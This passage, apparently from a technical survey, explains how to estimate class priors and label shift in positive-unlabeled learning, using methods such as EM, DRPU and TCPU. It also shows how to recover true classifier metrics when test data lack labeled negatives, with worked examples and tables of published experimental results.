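| IMDb film reviews | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 7 | 12 | – | – |

The best-bin estimator alone was no better than DEDPUL. Most of the improvement came from retraining the classifier between estimates. The results depend heavily on the classifier. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table come from a network designed for images. With a simpler, fully connected network on the first task, TEDⁿ was off by 22.5 points and DEDPUL by 13.8.

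The errors in the middle four columns would probably be larger in practice. For those four methods, but not for TEDⁿ, Garg and colleagues stopped training when the classifier was most accurate on data with labeled negatives, which someone with only PU data doesn't have. Without this early stopping, the four methods' estimates got worse as the network memorized unlabeled positives as negatives.

All these estimators give the share of positives in the unlabeled sample they receive. In one-sample data, that share is π_u, unless the labeled positives go back into the sample first. The estimators also assume that the known positives are all positive. If 10% of them are negatives and π is 0.4, the smallest ratio is 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 even when the two classes are easy to separate. Jain and colleagues correct for this by also estimating how much of the "positive" sample could consist of items like the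 unlabeled ones, which requires irreducibility in both directions.

### Regrouping

Yao and colleagues try to reduce the bias when irreducibility fails. They move a small group of negatives into the positive class, choosing those in a region A where negatives are rarest relative to positives. The remaining negatives are absent from A, so the altered problem has a purely positive region. Its class prior is

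π + (1 − π)·P−(A)

In the example where the smallest ratio is 0.7, let A be all values above 2, which contains 3.3% of the negatives. The new estimate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.033 = 0.613, so the bias falls from 10 percentage points to about 1.

But nobody can do this with PU data, because it requires knowing which items in A are negative. The practical version copies the 10% of unlabeled items that look most like known positives into the positive sample, whatever their true class. Yao and colleagues write that regrouping has no effect when irreducibility holds. Zhu and colleagues prove that the practical version always lowers the limit of the estimate, so that limit is too low when irreducibility holds.

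The drop can be large. Suppose the two samples are the same size. In the copied region, the density of the enlarged positive sample is (p+ + p)/1.1, so a smallest ratio of 0.7 becomes

1.1 × 0.7/1.7 ≈ 0.45

The true prior is 0.6, so with unlimited data this error is larger than the original one. In the plain Gaussian example, the estimate falls from the correct value of 0.30 to 0.25.

Even so, regrouping reduced the average error of all five estimators that Yao and colleagues tested on nine real datasets. KM2's error fell from 11.7 to 11.1 points, and AlphaMax's from 11.6 to 10.0. This is probably because estimates from a few thousand items tend to be too high, so lowering them helps on average. But on the shuttle dataset, where KM2 was already accurate, regrouping raised its error at every sample size, from 1.8 to 3.0 points at the largest. Regrouping is therefore better understood as a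 downward adjustment than as a way to recover the missing information.

### Information from outside the data

Zhu and colleagues' method uses outside knowledge about posteriors. If the user knows that the highest posterior is s, then π is s times the smallest ratio. In the failing example, s is 0.857 and the smallest ratio is 0.7, so π is 0.857 × 0.7 = 0.6. More generally, the user supplies an upper limit on each item's posterior. The method keeps each unlabeled item with a probability equal to its limit, runs an ordinary estimator on what is left, and multiplies the result by the share of items kept. The answer is exact if the limit is tight where it matters. A loose limit can still reduce the bias and in theory never increases it.

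Such limits sometimes exist. For example, survey answers give an upper limit on the probability of a purchase, because people are more likely to say they would buy a product than to buy it. Zhu and colleagues tested four estimators in ten settings that violate irreducibility. Their method reduced the error in 38 of the 40 comparisons, while regrouping reduced it in 18. However, their method had an advantage because it used extra data that regrouping didn't.

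Another option is to assume a shape for the density ratio. If log(p+/p−) is a straight line, as in the plain Gaussian example, the crowded middle of the data contains information about π, and the estimate no longer depends on a few items in the tail. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) uses a model-based approach and also gives confidence intervals for π. In simulations where the known positives were representative, the 95% intervals reached their stated coverage as the samples grew. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) allows more flexible shapes. However, assuming the wrong shape can give a precise but wrong estimate.

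Independence between features can also replace irreducibility. Suppose two features are independent within each class, but each is distributed differently in the two classes. If a candidate prior leaves positives among the supposed negatives, the two features will be dependent there, which shows that the prior is wrong. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026), which covers two unlabeled samples, and *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) both explore independence conditions.

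*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) still uses the best-bin estimator, though it notes that any other PU estimator would fit its method. Neither this use nor the 2021 comparison shows whether the best-bin estimator is the most accurate today. For images and text, TEDⁿ is a reasonable first choice if the classifier is good and some items are unmistakably positive.

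If experts can identify negatives, labeling a small random sample is often better than any of these methods. With 200 labeled items and a true prior of 0.3, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, and the estimate requires neither irreducibility nor a good classifier. However, a sample from the training population gives only π, not π′.

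## Estimating the share of positives after deployment

Training data contain no information about π′, so without deployment data one must either assume a value or use a cut-off that is tolerable at every value. The minimax rule picks the cut-off with the lowest worst-case error rate. In the two-Gaussian example that cut-off is 0, which misclassifies 15.9% of items whatever π′ is.

A batch of unlabeled items from deployment often allows a better estimate of the share of positives. Fully labeled training data can be used to estimate p+ and p−, so only their proportions in the batch are unknown.

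### Counting flags and averaging posteriors

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. The true share is probably higher than 5%, because a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare tends to leave doubtful cases unflagged.

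The flags can be converted into an estimate. If F′ is the share of deployment items that the classifier flags, then F′ = π′·TPR + (1 − π′)·FPR, and so

π′ = (F′ − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the classifier detects 60% of pneumonia cases and flags 0.04% of patients without pneumonia. If it flags 5% of all patients, the estimated share with pneumonia is (0.05 − 0.0004)/(0.6 − 0.0004), or 8.3%.

With more than two classes, the same calculation requires inverting the confusion matrix, the table of how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. Epidemiologists used the idea as early as 1966. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the truth even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, provided that only the class prior shifts, every class found in deployment also occurs in the training data, and the matrix is invertible. For two classes, the last condition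 means that TPR and FPR differ. They also use the classifier's outputs to detect a shift, because if only the prior can change, the share of flags changes exactly when the prior does.

In 2002 Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, had proposed an alternative that uses posteriors instead of flags. It is a case of expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with missing data:

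1. Start by guessing that π′ equals the training prior π.
2. Convert every deployment item's posterior to the guessed prior, by multiplying its odds by the guessed prior odds and dividing by the training prior odds.
3. Average the converted posteriors. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

In the Gaussian example with π = 0.7 and a true π′ of 0.3, the guesses fall from 0.7 to 0.489, 0.385, 0.339 and 0.318, and continue down to 0.3.

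Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 patients from each class and tested them on samples with 20% positives. The table shows averages over 100 networks per dataset.

| Dataset | Estimated π′: EM | Estimated π′: confusion matrix | Accuracy: uncorrected | Accuracy: EM | Accuracy: confusion matrix | Accuracy: true π′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
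| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

Both corrections recovered most of the accuracy that the true prior would have given. But on two of the three datasets, even a network corrected with the true prior did no better than the 80% accuracy of labeling every patient negative, because knowing π′ corrects the threshold but can't make up for a poor classifier.

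Unlike the confusion-matrix method, EM relies on the classifier's posteriors being calibrated. Suppose a classifier in the Gaussian example, trained at π = ½, reports a posterior of 95% for every item above 0 and 5% for every item below. The correct figures are 84.1% and 15.9%. With π′ = 0.3 and unlimited data, EM then converges to 0.35. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) analyze a similar example and find that the error is proportional both to the size of the shift and to the miscalibration. They also prove that EM's target, the maximum-likelihood estimate, is consistent when the posteriors are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible.

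With calibrated networks, the maximum-likelihood estimate had up to ten times lower squared error than the confusion-matrix estimate. Garg and colleagues attribute the difference to information lost in the confusion matrix, which counts a barely flagged item the same as an obvious positive.

### DRPU: a density ratio and a list of thresholds

Positive and unlabeled data supply neither a false positive rate nor posteriors unless π is known. Nakajima and Sugiyama call their solution DRPU, for density ratio estimation for PU learning. It postpones every use of a class prior until after training:

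1. Train a model r(x) to estimate the density ratio p+(x)/p(x) from the known positives and the unlabeled items.
2. Estimate π from held-out data with the smallest-ratio method from the previous section, using thresholds on r.
3. Save the thresholds that 1, 2, 3 and so on of the held-out positives exceed. The training data are no longer necessary.
4. When unlabeled items arrive from deployment, repeat the second step with them in place of the training unlabeled items. The smallest ratio now estimates π′.
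5. Use both estimates to move the cut-off on r.

The first step works without π because of how the objective simplifies. Let r* be the true density ratio. The average squared error of r over the unlabeled population is Eu[(r − r*)²]. Since r* = p+/p, the average Eu[r·r*] equals E+[r], so half the squared error is

½·Eu[r²] − E+[r] + a constant

Both averages can be estimated from PU data. A flexible network can overfit this objective, so Nakajima and Sugiyama add a non-negative correction like the one in nnPU. This correction requires only a lower bound on π, which they tune on held-out data.

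Like the estimate of π, the estimate of π′ can depend on the few items in the tail of the distribution.

Nakajima and Sugiyama included DRPU in the experiments described earlier, in which correcting nnPU with estimated priors made almost no difference. The table shows accuracy, averaged over 10 trials, at the lowest and highest of the four values of π′. PUa is the corrected version of nnPU. VPU trains without a prior and doesn't correct for shift.

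| Dataset | π | π′ | nnPU | PUa | VPU | DRPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.2 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.8 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 95.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.6 | 0.2 | 91.7 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.6 | 0.8 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.4 | 0.2 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 85.8 | 91.4 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.4 | 0.8 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 86.1 | 91.3 |
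| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 82.9 | 92.5 |

DRPU had the highest average accuracy on every dataset, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. Its largest lead over nnPU at a single prior was on CIFAR-10. On Kuzushiji-MNIST at π′ = 0.2, it led by 9.5 points.

These leads are weak evidence about density ratios as a training method, because both nnPU and PUa had to rely on KM2's poor prior estimates, mentioned earlier. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, KM2 was off by an average of 14 percentage points when the true share was 0.4 and by 19 points when it was 0.2, while DRPU's own estimator was off by less than 2 points at both. On Kuzushiji-MNIST, nnPU and DRPU ranked items almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.9505 and 0.9507, so the 9.5-point gap must come mainly from where each placed its cut-off. nnPU was usually more accurate than DRPU when both received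 the true prior and nothing shifted, so an experiment is still needed that gives PUa the priors DRPU estimated.

DRPU still requires irreducibility to estimate the priors correctly. Nakajima and Sugiyama tested it on the mixed Gaussians from the previous section, where the smallest ratio converges to 0.7 although π is 0.6. For the same reason, the estimate of π′ is 0.55 when the true value is 0.4. With these two wrong priors and unlimited data, the cut-off would be −0.13 instead of 0.35, and the error rate would be 30.3% instead of 28.7%. Ignoring the shift would give an error rate of 32.0%, so correcting for it still helps here, even with both priors wrong.

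### TCPU: matching averages

Mielniczuk and colleagues published a different estimator in 2026, TCPU, which doesn't train a model at all. It compares averages. Let m+, m and m′ be the average of some feature among the known positives, the training unlabeled items and the deployment items, and let m− be its unknown average among negatives. Since m = π·m+ + (1 − π)·m−, and likewise for m′,

m+ − m = (1 − π)·(m+ − m−)

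m+ − m′ = (1 − π′)·(m+ − m−)

Dividing the second line by the first removes the unknown average:

π′ = 1 − (1 − π) × (m+ − m′)/(m+ − m)

In the Gaussian example with π = 0.2 and π′ = 0.8, the average of x is 1 among positives, 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in the training population, and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in deployment. The formula gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.4/1.6 = 0.8, which matches π′.

With many features, the two differences become vectors, d = m+ − m and d′ = m+ − m′. Under class prior shift they point in the same direction, but in finite samples they only do so roughly. TCPU therefore chooses the π′ that makes the vector (1 − π′)·d − (1 − π)·d′ as short as possible. Setting the derivative of its squared length to zero gives

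π′ = 1 − (1 − π) × (d·d′)/(d·d)

where the dots between vectors are inner products.

Plain averages fail if positives and negatives have the same mean and differ only in spread. TCPU avoids this with a Gaussian kernel, which scores the similarity of two items between 0 and 1 and amounts to comparing the averages of infinitely many features. Nobody has to compute those features. If S(a, b) is the average similarity between items from two samples, with u for the training unlabeled items and u′ for the deployment items, then

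d·d′ = S(+, +) − S(+, u) − S(+, u′) + S(u, u′)

Mielniczuk and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to π′ whenever p+ and p− differ and π is known and below 1. Irreducibility is needed only when π has to be estimated, which they do with KM2.

The formula multiplies 1 − π by a ratio that doesn't depend on π, so the error in π′ is the error in π times (1 − π′)/(1 − π). A good estimate of π therefore matters most when positives become rarer. If the share of positives rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the factor is ¼, and assuming π = 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.825 for π′. If the share falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the factor is 4, and assuming π = 0.75 gives an estimate of 0.

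### Twenty runs against two rivals

Mielniczuk and colleagues tested TCPU on synthetic, image and tabular data, repeating each setting 20 times. They compared it with DRPU and with KM2 applied to the known positives and the deployment items, without the unlabeled training sample. The table shows the average error in percentage points on the image datasets when π was 0.1 and a quarter of the positives had labels.

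| Dataset | True π′ | TCPU | DRPU | KM2 on deployment items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20% | 10.9 | 50.7 | 9.5 |
| MNIST | 80% | 5.8 | 8.3 | 69.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 6.0 | 33.4 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 2.2 | 7.3 | 66.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 4.0 | 14.9 | 4.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 1.8 | 4.3 | 56.0 |

KM2 badly underestimated large shares. When the true share was 80%, its average error was 69.5 points, so its estimate was typically about 10%. DRPU overestimated on MNIST and CIFAR-10, most severely when few deployment items were positive. TCPU avoided both failures, and its errors were smaller at 80% than at 20%, as the factor (1 − π′)/(1 − π) predicts.

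These conditions were unfavorable to DRPU. The samples had 2,000 items, of which only about 65 were labeled positives, and DRPU has to train a network on some of them and set its thresholds with the rest. When half of the positives were labeled (about 180 items), its error on CIFAR-10 at π′ = 20% fell from 33.4 to 7.6 points, compared with 6.1 for TCPU. On Fashion-MNIST, its error was 2.2 points, compared with 4.1 for TCPU. But on four small tabular datasets with π = 0.1, DRPU's average error was exactly π′ in every setting, so its estimate must have been 0 each time.

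TCPU was inaccurate on some datasets. On Waveform, a tabular dataset, its average error at a true share of 20% was between 15.6 and 16.9 percentage points. On Segment with π = 0.5 and π′ = 20%, its error was 10.1 points, compared with 2.8 for DRPU.

Another disadvantage is the time needed to compare all pairs of items, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. Computing the estimate for the synthetic data took 2.8 seconds with 500 items, 84 seconds with 2,000 and about 55 minutes with 10,000. Mielniczuk and colleagues describe TCPU as faster than its rivals, which was true on the image datasets, but on the synthetic data TCPU took 84 seconds and DRPU took 49. They suggest using a random sample of pairs to save time.

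The kernel version also needs the original training items at deployment, to compare them with the new ones. An organization that must delete its training data therefore can't use the kernel version. DRPU keeps only the model, its estimate of π and a list of thresholds. The version with a fixed set of ordinary features would need only the stored averages m+ and m.

### If the positives drift

Mielniczuk and colleagues also tested what happens when p+ changes. Their synthetic negatives had ten features, each following N(0,1), and the training positives had a mean of 1 on every feature. In deployment they moved the positives' mean to 1 + g. TCPU's errors stayed small for small shifts and grew for larger ones, more so when g was negative.

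The version with plain means shows why any such movement distorts the estimate. With π = 0.2 and π′ = 0.8 in the Gaussian example, moving the positives by g makes the estimate 0.8 + 0.4g. If they move half a unit toward the negatives (g = −0.5), the estimate drops to 0.6, because the average shifts in the same direction whether there are fewer positives or the positives look more like negatives.

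The kernel formula suggests why the asymmetry occurs. When deployment positives move toward the negatives, S(+, u′) falls and, if the unlabeled sample is mostly negative, S(u, u′) rises. Both changes lower the estimate. When the positives move away from the negatives, both similarities fall and their effects partly cancel.

TCPU minimizes the length of a vector, and the length that remains could serve as a partial warning. It should be close to zero under pure class prior shift, so a large value is a sign that something else has changed. This check would miss a drift along the direction of d, as it does in the one-dimensional example.

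### How precise the estimate can be

A point estimate of π′ doesn't show how uncertain it is. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, simulated two normal distributions with equal variances, like those in the running example, and estimated a true π′ of 20% from 100 labeled training items and only 50 deployment items. With a strong score (AUC 0.96), the 90% confidence intervals were about 25 to 29 percentage points wide. With a weak score (AUC 0.76) and a training set with two-thirds positives, a task Tasche calls "rather hopeless", they were 47 to 70 points wide.

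Maximum likelihood gave some of the shortest intervals and the simple confusion-matrix method gave some of the longest, which is consistent with Garg and colleagues' point about lost information. Using a better classifier shortened the intervals far more than using a better estimation method.

Small samples also cause bias. When few items are positive, chance can make the estimated share negative, and most methods then report 0. With the weak score and a true share of 5%, maximum likelihood returned 0 in 44% of runs, but its average estimate was 8.3% because no estimate could fall below 0 to balance the ones that were too high. The other methods' averages ranged from 9.5% to 18.3%.

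Tasche recommends the bootstrap for the intervals. It randomly redraws the training positives, the training negatives and the deployment items from the original samples, repeats the estimate many times and reports the range of the results. Shortcuts can fail under a large shift. When the share of positives fell from 67% to 20%, one published alternative produced 90% intervals that contained the true share in the sample only 14% to 22% of the time.

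For PU data, the bootstrap would have to include estimating π, and it still wouldn't reveal bias caused by a failure of irreducibility. Mielniczuk and colleagues give a guaranteed error bound for TCPU that can be computed from the data, but it assumes that π is known and is very loose. In the Gaussian example with π = 0.2 and 2,000 items in each of the three samples, the 95% bound is 32 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 83,000 items per sample.

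Even a rough estimate can be useful if the shift is large. For the classifier trained at π = 0.7 and used at π′ = 0.3, estimating π′ by counting flags among 50 items has a standard error of 11 points if the true and false positive rates are known. An error of that size lowers accuracy by a little over half a point, whereas ignoring the shift lowers it by 8.2 points. But if the share had only fallen from 0.35 to 0.3, ignoring the change would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points, and correcting for it with an estimate from 50 items would usually lower accuracy more. As a rough rule, correction helps when the shift is larger than the standard error of the estimate.

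Saerens and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. Correcting a classifier when nothing had shifted slightly lowered its accuracy, so they advise correcting only after a likelihood-ratio test finds a significant change. They also found that varying the deployment sample from 100 to 1,000 items hardly mattered. However, they averaged the estimates over ten runs. An average can show bias, but not how much single estimates vary, which matters to an operator who has only one sample.

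The share is hardest to estimate when positives are rare. The detector from the second section flags 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. With 10,000 deployment items and a true share of 0.1%, the standard error is 0.26 percentage points, more than twice the share itself. If the false positive rate is really 5.1% instead of the assumed 5%, the estimate also rises from 0.1% to 0.22%. When positives are this rare, it is better to label some deployment items. Reviewers who checked the roughly 500 flagged items would find about nine real positives. Dividing that count by the detector's recall, and then by 10,000, would give an estimate of the share with a standard error of about 0.03 points.

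## Scoring a classifier when the test set has no labeled negatives

If the test set, like the training set, has no labeled negatives, measuring a classifier's performance also requires a class prior. For example, a test set might have 1,000 labeled positives and a separate pool of 10,000 unlabeled items, 30% of them positive. The detector that flags 90% of positives and 5% of negatives would flag 900 of the labeled positives and 3,050 of the unlabeled items (2,700 positives and 350 negatives).

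Counting the unlabeled items as negatives gives a false positive rate of 0.305 instead of 0.05. The apparent precision is 900/3,950 = 0.228, and the apparent F1 is 0.364. Apparent precision and F1 also depend on the size of the pool. With 1,000 unlabeled items, the apparent precision would be 0.747. The true precision on the pool is 2,700/3,050 = 0.885 at either size.

A worse classifier can even have a higher apparent accuracy than a better one. The detector has an apparent accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 90.9% for one that never predicts a positive. Their true accuracies on the pool are 93.5% and 70%, respectively.

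*Imperfect gold standard gene sets yield inaccurate evaluation of causal gene identification* (2024) describes this problem in genetics, where researchers test methods for finding causal genes against a list of known ones and treat every other gene as non-causal. If every gene on the list is causal, this always understates precision. In one-sample data where the labeled positives are chosen at random, the apparent precision is the true precision times the share of positives that are labeled. If a third of them are labeled, a true precision of 0.885 would appear as 0.295.

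Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, worked through the two-Gaussian example with π = 0.3. A tenth of their items were labeled positive, and a quarter of those labels were wrong. True accuracy peaked at 0.86 with a cut-off of 0.42, but apparent accuracy peaked at 0.90 with a cut-off that classified almost no items as positive. The best cut-off was 0.19 for true F1 and 0.50 for apparent F1. Using 0.50 instead of 0.19 lowers true F1 by only about 0.02. The best cut-off for both true and apparent BER was 0, as the identity for contaminated labels implies.

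### Recovering the true metrics

PU test data directly supply the true positive rate, from the labeled positives, and the share F of the unlabeled pool that the classifier flags. Subtracting the hidden positives from F, as in PU training, gives the false positive rate, and the other metrics follow:

FPR = (F − π·TPR) / (1 − π)

precision = π·TPR / F

F1 = 2π·TPR / (π + F)

accuracy = 1 − π − F + 2π·TPR

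With π = 0.3, these give a false positive rate of 0.05, a precision of 0.27/0.305 = 0.885, an F1 of 0.54/0.605 = 0.893 and an accuracy of 0.935. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derives the conversions for the false positive rate, precision and AUC, and Ramola and colleagues added accuracy and F1. The AUC conversion is the earlier identity solved for the true AUC. For one-sample data, the labeled positives must go back into the pool before F is calculated.

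The formulas also assume that the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives. Kumar and Lambert (2024), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, note that this assumption often fails in healthcare. Suppose 30% of the pool is sick, and the detector catches 90% of diagnosed patients but only 80% of all sick people. If it flags 27.5% of the pool, the formula gives a precision of 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.275 = 0.98, but the true precision is 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.275 = 0.87.

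### What a wrong prior does to the result

The table shows what the formulas give for the same detector when the assumed prior varies.

| Assumed π | FPR | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.239 | 0.295 | 0.444 | 0.775 |
| 0.20 | 0.156 | 0.590 | 0.713 | 0.855 |
| 0.30 (correct) | 0.050 | 0.885 | 0.893 | 0.935 |
| 0.33 | 0.012 | 0.974 | 0.935 | 0.959 |

The prior can't exceed 0.305/0.9 ≈ 0.339, because the detector would then have to flag more positives than its total number of flagged items. Below that limit, a higher assumed prior makes the detector look better on every measure.

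Claesen, Davis and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, use the prior, meaning the share of positives among the unlabeled items, to bound a classifier's performance. If the classifier beats guessing, a prior known to be too low gives a lower bound on the ROC and precision-recall curves, and one known to be too high gives an upper bound. Counting all unlabeled items as negatives assumes a prior of zero. They suggest taking the prior from outside sources where possible, such as published estimates of how common diabetes is.

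Their method also accounts for sampling error in the true positive rate. If the test set had only 100 labeled positives and the detector flagged 90 of them, a 95% interval for the rate would run from about 0.84 to 0.96. With π known to be 0.3, between 2,520 and 2,880 of the 3,050 flags in the pool would be correct, so precision would be between 0.83 and 0.94.

When positives are rare, a wrong prior distorts estimated precision much more than the estimated false positive rate. At 0.1% positives, the detector flags 5.085% of the pool, so counting every item as negative gives almost the right false positive rate. But estimated precision is proportional to the assumed prior, so assuming 0.2% positives would double it.

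Jain and colleagues tested their conversions on 12 datasets. They trained neural networks to tell labeled from unlabeled items and compared the recovered AUC and AUPRC with the values calculated from the true labels. The table shows average absolute errors over 50 runs on five of the datasets, when all the labeled positives were truly positive. AlphaMax, described earlier, was used to estimate the priors.

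| Dataset | π | True AUC | AUC error: uncorrected | AUC error: true prior | AUC error: estimated prior | True AUPRC | AUPRC error: uncorrected | AUPRC error: true prior | AUPRC error: estimated prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat | 0.09 | 0.981 | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.882 | 0.265 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| Bank | 0.10 | 0.884 | 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.088 | 0.478 | 0.158 | 0.029 | 0.382 |
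| Spambase | 0.23 | 0.961 | 0.118 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.892 | 0.390 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Mushroom | 0.41 | 1.000 | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.004 | 0.056 |
| Wine | 0.57 | 0.815 | 0.188 | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.849 | 0.641 | 0.033 | 0.085 |

With the true prior, the correction reduced the errors in AUC and AUPRC on all 12 datasets. With an estimated prior, it doubled the error in AUC on the bank data and more than doubled the error in AUPRC, which contradicts Jain and colleagues' conclusion that the corrected measures were "uniformly more accurate".

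The AUC formula shows how this can happen. If the assumed prior is π̃, the recovered AUC is

½ + (AUC − ½) × (1 − π)/(1 − π̃)

On the bank data, estimates of the share of positives were off by 0.24 on average. An overestimate of that size gives a corrected area under the curve of ½ + 0.384 × 0.905/0.667 ≈ 1.02, which exceeds the maximum of 1. Jain and colleagues cut such values to 1. They got somewhat better results by recovering the two error rates at every threshold, deleting impossible points and measuring the area under the remaining curve.

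Ramola and colleagues ran a similar test on 14 biomedical datasets. They recovered the metrics almost perfectly with the true priors, but estimated priors generally gave values that were a little too high. This is expected from estimators that overestimate the prior when irreducibility fails, so metrics recovered with an estimated prior are more likely to overstate a classifier's performance than to understate it.

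If the prior is too uncertain to use, it may still be possible to put a lower bound on AUC. *pu_auc.py*, the reference code for a 2026 preprint on confidence intervals for AUC, re-estimates the prior and the AUC on hundreds of resampled datasets. If the standard deviation of the estimated prior reaches 0.25, the program reports only a lower confidence limit for the apparent AUC. This limit also holds for the true AUC, without an estimate of the prior, because the true AUC is at least as high as the apparent one for any classifier that ranks better than chance.

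### Lee and Liu's criterion

Choosing the better of two classifiers can require less information than scoring either. One way is to use the criterion mentioned earlier, from Lee and Liu's *Learning with Positive and Unlabeled Examples Using Weighted Logistic Regression* (2003):

TPR² / F = precision × recall / π

The unknown π is the same for every classifier tested on the same pool, so it can't affect their ranking. The detector scores 0.81/0.305 = 2.66. The stricter detector from the second section, which flags 70% of positives and 1% of negatives, scores 0.49/0.217 = 2.26. A classifier that flags everything scores 1, and a perfect classifier scores 1/π, or 3.33.

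The criterion usually ranks classifiers in the same order as F1, but not always. For example, a classifier with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 has a higher product of precision and recall than one with 0.7 for both (0.50 against 0.49), but a lower F1 (0.67 against 0.70).

Lee and Liu used the criterion to choose among four regularization settings, which control how closely a model fits its training data. They classified posts from 20 newsgroups, treating each group in turn as the positive class, and compared their criterion with choosing the setting that had the lowest apparent BER. The table shows average F1 on test data with true labels.

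| Positives left unlabeled | Best of the four settings | Chosen by Lee and Liu's criterion | Chosen by BER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.763 | 0.762 | 0.708 |
| 30% | 0.757 | 0.754 | 0.646 |
| 70% | 0.675 | 0.659 | 0.619 |

BER did worse even when every label was correct, so contamination isn't the main reason. Only about 5% of the posts were positive, and at that share BER gives false alarms much less weight than F1 does. The experiment therefore shows that the criterion suits people who want a high F1, but it doesn't show that BER is unreliable.

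The ranking applies to the population that the unlabeled items came from. In a deployment population with 1% positives, the order would reverse, with the original detector scoring 13.8 and the stricter one 29.0. In another of Lee and Liu's experiments, the data used for selection had about 2% positives and the test set had 5%, yet the chosen settings came within 0.002 of the best average F1, though this was a mild test because there were only four settings to choose from.

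Calculating F from unlabeled deployment items solves this problem. Class prior shift doesn't change the true positive rate, so the old labeled positives can still be used to estimate it. The criterion then ranks classifiers for deployment without requiring π or π′.

Setting each classifier's threshold to flag the same share of labeled positives, say 90%, also avoids the need for either prior. The classifier that flags the fewest unlabeled items then has the lowest false positive rate. At that recall, it also has the best precision, F1 and accuracy at every class prior.

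### Restating a score for deployment

An actual score for deployment does require priors. First use π to recover the false positive rate from the test pool. Then replace π with the chosen π′ and calculate the share of items the classifier would flag in deployment:

F′ = π′·TPR + (1 − π′)·FPR

The earlier formulas then give precision, F1 and accuracy, with π′ and F′ in place of π and F. BER and AUC stay the same, while AUPRC requires recalculating precision at every threshold.

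At π′ = 0.01, the detector's precision is 0.154 and its F1 is 0.263, as in the second section. But restating these metrics at π′ can greatly magnify an error in π. If the tester assumes that 33% of the pool is positive when the true share is 30%, the recovered false positive rate falls from 0.05 to 0.012, and the restated precision rises from 0.154 to 0.43. If the tester assumes 20%, the restated precision falls to 0.055.

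With unlabeled items from deployment, F′ can be measured directly. Precision, F1 and accuracy then require π′ but not π.

### Choosing among trained models

Model selection became a subject of benchmarks in its own right because researchers had often used labels that a PU practitioner would not have. Wang and colleagues point out that many published comparisons choose models by their accuracy on validation data with true labels. Their 2025 benchmark compares this "oracle" with two criteria that use only PU data. One is the proxy AUC described earlier, and the other is a proxy accuracy:

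2π·TPR + (1 − F)

This equals the true accuracy plus π, so with the correct prior it ranks models by accuracy, apart from sampling error. A wrong prior can change the ranking. On the pool with 30% positives, the original detector is more accurate than the stricter one (93.5% versus 90.3%), but a tester who assumes 20% would choose the stricter one.

The table shows test results on one CIFAR-10 task with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Each column heading gives the test metric, followed by the criterion used to select the model. Corrected nnPU adds the labeled positives to the unlabeled data.

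| Algorithm | Accuracy: proxy accuracy | Accuracy: proxy AUC | Accuracy: oracle | AUC: proxy accuracy | AUC: proxy AUC | AUC: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnPU | 82.0 | 75.6 | 82.4 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| nnPU, corrected | 85.5 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| VPU | 84.9 | 65.7 | 85.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| P³MIX-E | 72.7 | 50.0 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Holistic-PU | 50.2 | 50.0 | 81.8 | 64.6 | 69.5 | 90.6 |

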